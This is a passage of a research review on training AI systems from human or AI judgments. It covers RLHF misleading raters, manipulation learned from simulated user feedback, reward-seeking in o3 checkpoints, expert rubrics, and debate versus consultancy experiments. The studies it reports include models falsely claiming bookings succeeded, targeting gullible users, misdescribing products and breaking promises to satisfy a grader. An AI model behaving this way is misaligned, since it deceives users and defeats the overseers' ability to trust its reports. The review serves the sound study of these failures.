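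Chandna and colleagues blame the shortened stories for the original result, but their own check only partly supports this. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, as it had originally. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning may also have contributed to the original result.

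They also didn't repeat the experiment with people, so we don't know whether *b* went up. The model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its wrong answers could have become easier or harder to spot. The repaired experiment is encouraging, though, because it shows that a model with the facts in front of it can learn to be right even from a general reward.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have the same problem. They also say they deliberately hid the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long article. The last point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question also wasn't given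 most of the story.

The reading task is still informative about questions that neither the assistant nor the rater can answer, such as whether two rarely combined drugs interact. On such questions, training can make the assistant more persuasive but not more accurate. The task is much less informative about questions like the one about verapamil, where the assistant could have learned the right answer.

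The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Nobody has rerun the task with these faults fixed, so the rise in wrong verdicts from 31.3% to 45.7% remains the best direct evidence for the prediction. Wen and colleagues didn't vary how much their evaluators knew, so the result shows how training on human approval affects evaluators with too little time to check, but not how much more it would mislead a novice than an expert.

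### Training on simulated users

The critics accept that training on users' feedback can teach a model to mislead people, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had co-written an experimental study of it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users.

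In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of concealment.

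Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant more often steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

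In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some users, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. The others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

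The users in the therapy setting wanted encouragement and didn't lack facts, but a model could pick up signs of domain knowledge in the same way. A pharmacist who asks about verapamil will probably mention enzymes and doses, while a patient may just ask whether the tablets are safe. An assistant trained on ratings from both could learn to be careful with the pharmacist and reassuring with the patient. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that some models gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated, but a model could also have learned this from its original training text.

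Paid raters offer some protection against this targeting. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, though these include not knowing pharmacology.

These results depend on instructions that Williams and colleagues wrote to make some users reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward it. It shows that a simple training method finds such users quickly when they exist, even when they are a very small minority.

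### Asking for the rating later

If raters approve bad advice because they expect it to work out, a developer could wait to collect their ratings until they know whether it did, but waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes dangerous. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcomes instead.

Liang and colleagues' main example is a shop assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution but be unable to see which of three models has it, while the assistant can see the full specifications. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant at the end of the chat. In their method, the customer rates it after a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the requirement. In both cases, another language model played the customer and supplied the ratings for training.

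As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while customers made worse purchases. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
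| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is scored as −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People who used the first assistant therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, yet straight after the chat they were as happy as people who used the second. A company that tested the two assistants with thumbs-up ratings would have seen almost no difference between them.

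Liang and colleagues say their method should help even if the simulation is inaccurate. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it gains nothing by doing so if the simulator never sees the chat, because the simulated television has the same resolution whatever the assistant said about it.

This removes a reason to mislead people, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. The shop simulation could work because somebody had a list of each television's features. To simulate what happens when a patient takes Paxlovid with verapamil, the simulator has to include the interaction between the drugs. If it doesn't, the simulated patient feels fine and rates the false reassurance highly. The method suits cases where the developer knows the outcome and the rater doesn't, which include many shopping questions and some medical ones.

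### Learning what the grader wants

Wen, Williams and Liang, each with colleagues, studied models that learned particular bad habits because a flawed reward favoured them. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. In this study, the grader was software rather than a person.

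A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts as its developers intend will behave the same way as long as the grader and developers agree. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of such behavior to imitate.

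In the test that followed, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version's behaviour but a large effect on the late version's. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treats broken promises as failures, but broke its promise after reasoning that the grader would mark an unfinished task as a fail.

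The researchers found a similar pattern with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. When two of the others disagreed, the results changed much less during training.

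These versions come from a single run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The tasks were also short, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably.

If models come to track human raters in the same way, better raters would solve only part of the problem. A model might give accurate answers where it predicts an expert will check them, and answers that are only convincing elsewhere. The experiment didn't involve human raters, so it is a reason to test for this behaviour rather than evidence that it happens.

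### Experts and the rubrics they write

The usual remedy is to have experts rate the answers. Experts are expensive and slow, so companies increasingly ask them to write a scoring guide, or rubric, describing what makes an answer good, and have a language model apply it.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to reword questions so that a search system would find better documents. The model tried eight rewordings of each of about 79,000 training questions. An expert who spent one minute on each rewording would need more than 10,000 hours, which gives a sense of the expert time saved.

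Instead, experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the new wording kept the question's meaning and names. After checking the rubric against the experts' grades, they had a language model apply it throughout training. They combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

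The combined reward improved search results by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another, compared with a pass-or-fail reward. But the gain may have little to do with expertise. The model learns by comparing eight attempts at each question, so it learns nothing if all eight fail and receive the same score. Scores differed within 44% of these groups of eight under the combined reward, but within only 6.5% under the pass-or-fail reward. A layperson's rubric might have worked as well, and the training questions were general ones with known answers. To find out what the experts contributed, the team would need to compare the experts' rubric with a layperson's on questions that only an expert can judge.

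How much knowledge a rubric contains also depends on how specific it is. Suppose a pharmacist writes that a good answer to the Paxlovid question must warn that ritonavir slows the breakdown of verapamil. A language model or a rater who knows no pharmacology could then notice if the warning was missing. A rubric that only asks whether the answer is "accurate and complete" doesn't tell the rater what to look for. But someone has to write specific criteria for each question or type of question, which takes up much of the time that rubrics are meant to save.

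Experts may also dislike the work. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and were uneasy about putting their knowledge into training data. They also found it hard to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. When the team ran short of examples from the experts, it used artificial ones. Wen and colleagues paid even students up to $9 for one verdict on a short program, and a specialist doctor would presumably cost much more.

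Experts also disagree, as the specialist and the two residents did over ChatGPT's answers in Krichevsky and colleagues' comparison. A developer who followed the specialist would count every error that only the specialist had noticed, along with any false alarms, while one who took the majority verdict would discard both.

Using a language model to apply the rubric can hide such disagreements. Developers usually check these models by comparing their scores with human ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a match proves little when the human scores are inconsistent, and that it can even look artificially good on vague tasks where people are unsure of their own ratings. The paper also found that researchers using the same well-known collection of rated summaries gave their AI judges different definitions of "fluency", and one gave no definition.

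Sometimes experts can't tell whether an answer is right either. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python and could run the code, yet they misjudged almost a third of the programs even before the model was trained with RLHF. More time would probably have helped them, but it would not help a pharmacist judge an answer about combining verapamil with a drug so new that nobody has studied the two together. The right answer in that case is that nobody knows, and an assistant gets credit for saying so only if the expert thought to include it in the rubric.

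## Debate and consultancy experiments with human judges

When no affordable rater knows a subject, a developer could have AI advisers argue over the answer in front of someone who doesn't know it, and use that person's verdict. Several teams have measured how often such verdicts are right. They give a judge two possible answers, one of them correct, and then either a debate between advisers or a consultancy with only one. In most of these experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

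### Making a judge who knows less

The easiest way to create an ignorant judge is to hide a text from them. The advisers read a short story, and the judge answers a question about its plot without seeing it. General knowledge is almost no help because the story is fiction. The advisers can quote from the story, and software marks genuine quotations, so the judge can trust those even while doubting everything else the advisers write.

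Experimenters can also hide nothing from the judge and choose a subject the judge doesn't know, such as contract law or nuclear fusion. This is closer to the situation of someone using an AI assistant. The patient with the Paxlovid prescription can read the published research on ritonavir, but doesn't know which parts matter or what follows from them. People also have half-formed opinions about real subjects, which they can't have about a story they have never heard of.

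Hiding the story from the judge does resemble one common situation, where a patient hasn't opened the leaflet that would answer their question. It is also convenient, because the experimenter can be confident that the question has an answer and that the judge doesn't know it.

### From short debates to persuasive ones

In the first experiments, debate did not help human judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long passage to write convincing explanations for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who had not read the full passage did no better with both explanations than without them. The writers could not respond to each other, so later that year the group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*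 (2022). Judges still did about as well without any arguments.

A year later, debate worked in an experiment by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The experiment used science-fiction stories and human advisers, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the advisers and decide when to stop. After each round, they gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from continuing until the advisers have quoted much of the story.

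Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. A judge who put 50% on each answer at the outset and stopped there would score log₂(0.5), or −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates, which is better than that baseline, and −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse.

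Unlike Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues used practised debaters, let judges ask questions, and did not fix the length of a session. They also told judges the right answer after every session, so judges could correct their habits. They did not test these features one at a time. Patients rarely get this kind of feedback.

When GPT-4 was the adviser, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and seldom responded to its opponent's arguments. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges in consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended a right one.

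In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument about a story, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Human judges were then right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. They were right 60% of the time when they had only the question and the two answers. In earlier research, people who could read the stories had scored 89% on a slightly less carefully filtered set of questions, so debate brought judges who had not read the stories close to the accuracy of people who could.

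Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were and measured the effect with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. Ordinary chats are much more like consultancy, and training on people's approval tends to make an assistant more persuasive, so this training could make users worse at judging its answers.

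### How a lone consultant hides the evidence

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The researchers reviewed every wrong verdict and found that in 52% of the consultancy errors (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant.

The consultants quoted more of the story than the debaters did, supplying about 402 characters of new text per round compared with 362 from the two debaters together. But they chose passages that supported their answer and left out the ones that didn't. A few judges drew out the missing evidence through careful questioning, but someone who hasn't read the story usually doesn't know that a passage is missing and so has no reason to ask for it. A consultant defending the false reassurance about Paxlovid could likewise quote ten true sentences from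 the leaflet and leave out the one about verapamil.

In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and will quote the missing passage if it helps them win, so debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the available evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Some errors fell into more than one category. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because practice could fix most of these errors, though they acknowledge that it would also improve the dishonest debater.

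### Ten unfamiliar scientific topics

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published the best test so far in which nothing was hidden from the judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about, including nuclear fusion, exascale computers and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up.

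Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that someone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one ever had. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. Next, some read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, while others questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement. Everyone then chose again. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, and each took part in only one session.

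| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Average confidence after | 67.9% | 73.4% |

The consultant changed many people's minds, but about as often toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. It raised their confidence by 16 points without improving their accuracy. Debate changed fewer minds, but mostly toward the right answer, even though debate readers couldn't ask questions and people with a consultant could.

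The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the nine-point gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 points and 4 points, but neither increase was significant. Across all three groups, 58 people moved from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a gain of about 10 points. This is probably a better estimate of the effect than 16 points.

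In the main debate group, people who started with a false general belief went from 20% right to 44%, so most of them were still wrong at the end. People who started with a true belief went from 62% to 70%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the wider misconception or only the point under discussion. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, since 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people tested on the debated question itself. But the comparison is too imprecise to show this, because the true difference could be more than 10 points in either direction.

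The highest accuracy came from combining verdicts. The researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving confident people more weight. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote gave almost the same gain, from 43.1% to 62.5%. However, the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had never voted together. Much of the gain also came from the debate itself, because the same 216 people improved by 13 points individually. When participants did discuss their verdicts, they became more confident but no more accurate.

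One of the debates suggests why people did better. The side defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A reader who has heard of Concorde can judge who is right without knowing anything about American aviation policy. If facts like this decided many of the debates, the results fit the prediction that debate helps when the judge can check the decisive point, but they provide little evidence about disputes where that point requires knowledge of pharmacology. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were simple in structure. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists verified them.

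Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI judges, with mixed results. Before the debates, the five larger models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but none of the other four changed significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers argue that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to gain, but they could still be talked out of a right answer.

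Shared mistakes were a problem for panels of AI judges. The researchers instructed some judges to start from false general beliefs and had the panels discuss each debate. Seven judges from different models, each with an invented background, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of identical judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority.

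### Presentation can move the verdict

Irving and colleagues' case for debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The honest side's advantage shrinks if judges reward a side for how it argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, in front of a human judge who had not read the story. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned a bonus for picking the culprit.

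In most debates, the researchers altered how one side presented its case without changing the facts of the story. They used four kinds of alteration, each designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The altered side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points).

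Estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence that presentation matters, but almost no evidence about which kind of change matters most. Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates in advance, keeping only those that swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the altered side and none away from it. Unscreened changes in style might have less effect.

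Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. (In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.) Self-reported expertise in judging debates, debating or detective stories didn't help either. Judges who called themselves very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, and those with little familiarity 58%. This gap is barely significant, and familiarity with detective stories isn't knowledge of the case, so these results don't show that a pharmacist would be as easy to sway about verapamil.

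About 30% of the judges who saw an altered debate could say afterwards which side was using biased arguments. They sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognizing the bias may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked the question after the verdict, and people who have just ruled against one side may be more likely to call it biased.

The paper also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. If speaking order caused this gap, it had a larger effect than any of the deliberate changes. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may just have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy in those two stories was 72% and 66%, compared with 51% and 29% in the other two.

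In one of the easier stories, about a stolen necklace, all the judges had access to the decisive clue, but their accuracy depended heavily on what they paid attention to. Of the 34 who based their verdict on physical evidence, such as heel marks, 29 were right. Of the 16 who relied on something else, often a colonel's large pockets, only 4 were right.

Across all the debates, the judges were right about 52% of the time. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing innocent suspects whom readers of the stories often blamed. They did not measure how judges would have done with a consultant or no help, so the experiment can't show whether debate beat the alternatives. It does show that a debater rewarded for winning can gain from presentation, whichever side is true.

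### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues hadn't read the stories, so they had no opinions about the plots. In 91% of the debates, the judge began within five percentage points of 50% confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who did have opinions, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite reference sources.

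| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both the mainstream judges and the sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy hurt the mainstream judges and may have helped the sceptics, so debate's advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream judges (15 points) but too small to be statistically reliable for the sceptics (5 points).

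The mainstream judges lost accuracy because they gave up correct answers too easily. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, 60% of them abandoned it, compared with 39% of sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic are also slower to trust a chatbot. Across both groups, the truth had an advantage, as it did with the confident participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A consultant who contradicted the judge changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the consultant was right, but still did so 51% of the time when it was wrong.

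Unsure judges were also much less likely to drop a right answer after debate than after consultancy. Among those who began with a right answer but no more than 40% confidence in it, 41% dropped it after consultancy and 12% after debate. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 sessions of each kind, but the same 68 people judged several claims each, so the sessions provide less independent evidence than they would with a different judge each time.

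### A steady margin and very different accuracy

In the four experiments that compared the two methods using either skilled human advisers or later AI models, debate finished nine or ten points ahead of consultancy:

| Experiment | What judges were asked about | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 78% | 88% |
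| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | 49% | 58% |

The similar margins may be a coincidence, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to matter. With hidden stories, judges who began near chance ended up right more than 80% of the time. Debate added 7 to 16 points with real subjects, but judges were still wrong on 30% to 42% of the questions.

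Hidden evidence probably explains much of this. A question about a story often has a passage that largely settles it, and the judge can understand that passage as soon as somebody quotes it. The judge lacks only access to the passage, which debate is very good at providing. On a real subject, the judge may also lack the knowledge to see why a fact matters, and there is usually no software to verify the quotations.

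Prior belief explains some of the rest, because a judge who starts with a false opinion has to give it up as well as compare the two cases. The experiments differ in many other ways, though, including how long the debates ran and how carefully the researchers selected their judges. None of these teams ran the cleaner test, which would keep the subject and the judges the same and vary only whether the judges could check the point that decides the debate.

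### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy looks worse in these experiments than an ordinary chat would, because the consultant is wrong half the time. Always following such a consultant gives 50% accuracy, while always following an assistant that is right 90% of the time gives 90%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore compared opposing arguments with a more realistic alternative, in which the adviser argues for its own answer and is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

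In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model whose direct answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate.

Those who had read both arguments finished with 73% correct and the others with 69%, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. Neither group beat the 75% that anyone could have got by accepting the model's answer every time. The arguments did help on the questions where the model was wrong, but only one question in four was of this kind, so the effect on the total was small. The researchers had not planned this analysis beforehand.

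Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model reached the right answer during the conversation without contradicting itself. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working as models become more consistent.

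In the second study, 106 paid freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions and were asked to research each one online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a GPT-4-written list of points to look up, but it did not help. Both groups ended up about as accurate as GPT-4. After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned $15 for every correct answer. They may have taken each true detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored about the same, 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

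Most users read the assistant's answer before they think of checking it, and seeing it first can act like the kind of prior belief that Rahman and colleagues studied.

A little arithmetic shows how much the adviser's error rate matters. Let *q* be the share of a consultant's answers that are right, and let *a* and *b* again be the chances that the judge accepts a right answer and a wrong one. Then

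judge's accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

When *q* is one half, this becomes (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, so accuracy depends only on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, *b* was 0.40 and accuracy was 74%, which makes *a* about 0.88. If the same judges had faced a consultant that was right 90% of the time, and had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have been right 85% of the time. With these values of *a* and *b*, judges do better to accept every answer once the consultant is right more than five times in six.

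In tests by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the full text answered 92.5% of questions about the hidden stories correctly, compared with 88% for people who watched a debate. Anyone who could trust such a model to report what it had read would do better to ask it directly. The extra work of a debate is worthwhile when the model might be defending a false answer, or when it makes many more mistakes than it did on these stories.

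## Debate and consultancy experiments with weaker models as judges

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so most of them are small. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges instead. They compared six methods on nine sets of questions and made about five million model calls.

The judge in these experiments is usually a smaller or older model than the advisers and stands in for a person who knows less than the advisers. Researchers can show the same debate to several judges, or repeat an experiment and change only the judge. They can also train the advisers on the judge's verdicts, which takes far more verdicts than anyone could collect from people.

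However, a small model and a patient are weak in different ways. The patient with the Paxlovid prescription can follow an argument but has never heard of ritonavir, while a small model's training data probably included a good deal about ritonavir, but the model may make mistakes in simple arithmetic. It was also trained on much of the same text as its advisers, so it may share their mistakes. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they gave model judges the debates that had helped people. Experiments with model judges can suggest which methods are worth trying with people, but they can't show how often a person would be right.

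Model judges also matter in their own right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use today's models to score the next generation during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace people's. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for any person to judge quickly. People would instead design the debate rules and audit the results.

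### When the judge can see everything

Each of the nine sets in the 2024 experiment supplied 128 questions with two possible answers. On three sets, the advisers could read an article that the judge couldn't, as in the experiments with hidden stories. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and university-level science, and the judge had the same information as the advisers but was usually worse at the subject. The advisers were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

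Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, but a judge answering without advisers was much harder to beat. When the advisers had an article to quote from, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still.

On text questions where the judge could see everything, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than without one, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did about the same. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues think the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to get much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was only as strong as the debaters.

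This fits the results with human judges, who also did much better with hidden stories than with real subjects. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the reason. Models learn mostly to answer questions, so they may be unfamiliar with judging debates and may improve with some extra training.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposes letting the consultant pick its own answer and rewarding it for convincing the judge. Roger notes that ordinary RLHF already works much like this, since it rewards a model for answers that the reward model rates highly. A form of debate that can't beat open consultancy may therefore not improve on current practice.

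Roger argues that open consultancy can work even if the adviser would like to deceive the judge. Suppose the best case for the right answer convinces the judge 55% of the time and the best case for the wrong answer 45% (these figures are invented). An adviser that can predict these rates and is rewarded for convincing the judge will always argue for the right answer. After training, Roger would take the adviser's choice as the final answer without consulting the judge. In a debate, the same judge would have to choose between the two cases, and might be right only a little more than half the time.

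If the two figures are reversed, the adviser picks the wrong answer every time. That could happen with the verapamil question if patients find the false reassurance more convincing than the warning. A consultant with a randomly assigned answer would at least defend the warning half the time. One reply to Roger's post makes the related objection that a layperson might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is a fraction and an equally plausible argument that it isn't, and that only a debate forces the judge to compare them.

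In another reply, a researcher who had run debate experiments defends the random assignment. When an adviser is usually right, a judge can do well just by agreeing, so it is hard to see what the judge's scrutiny adds. Random assignment therefore works well for measuring *a* − *b*, the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and wrong ones, but poorly for predicting how well a real assistant and its user would do.

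Kenton and colleagues tested the open versions by reusing sessions they had already run. They kept the consultancies in which the adviser was defending the answer it would have given itself, and in each debate they marked the debater that was doing the same. The models' own answers were right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

Debate lost its lead in overall accuracy, as judges did about as well after open consultancy as after open debate, and sometimes better. But in open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so *a* − *b* was close to zero. In open debate, judges accepted somewhat fewer of the right answers and rejected many more of the wrong ones. This difference doesn't show in the overall scores because most of the answers were right. It matters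 a great deal for training, because a model gains nothing by making fewer mistakes when *a* equals *b*.

### When a critic helps

The best comparison of debate with open consultancy comes from Elasky and colleagues, who used much newer models. In both setups, a proposer model writes an answer and defends it, and a weaker model that can see the whole problem judges whether the answer is correct. Debate adds a critic model, which decides whether it agrees with the answer before the two models give two rounds of speeches. Neither model has to defend an answer it considers wrong.

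The researchers used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out from examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. They checked the programs against hidden tests and the puzzle answers against the correct grids. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The stronger model solved about 9 to 50 percentage points more of the problems than the judge did, depending on the pairing.

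Their main measure is macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. If 61% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38. A commenter on the researchers' own post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), objected that this measure could favour debate just because consultancy makes judges agree more. They replied with the changes in plain accuracy, which the table includes:

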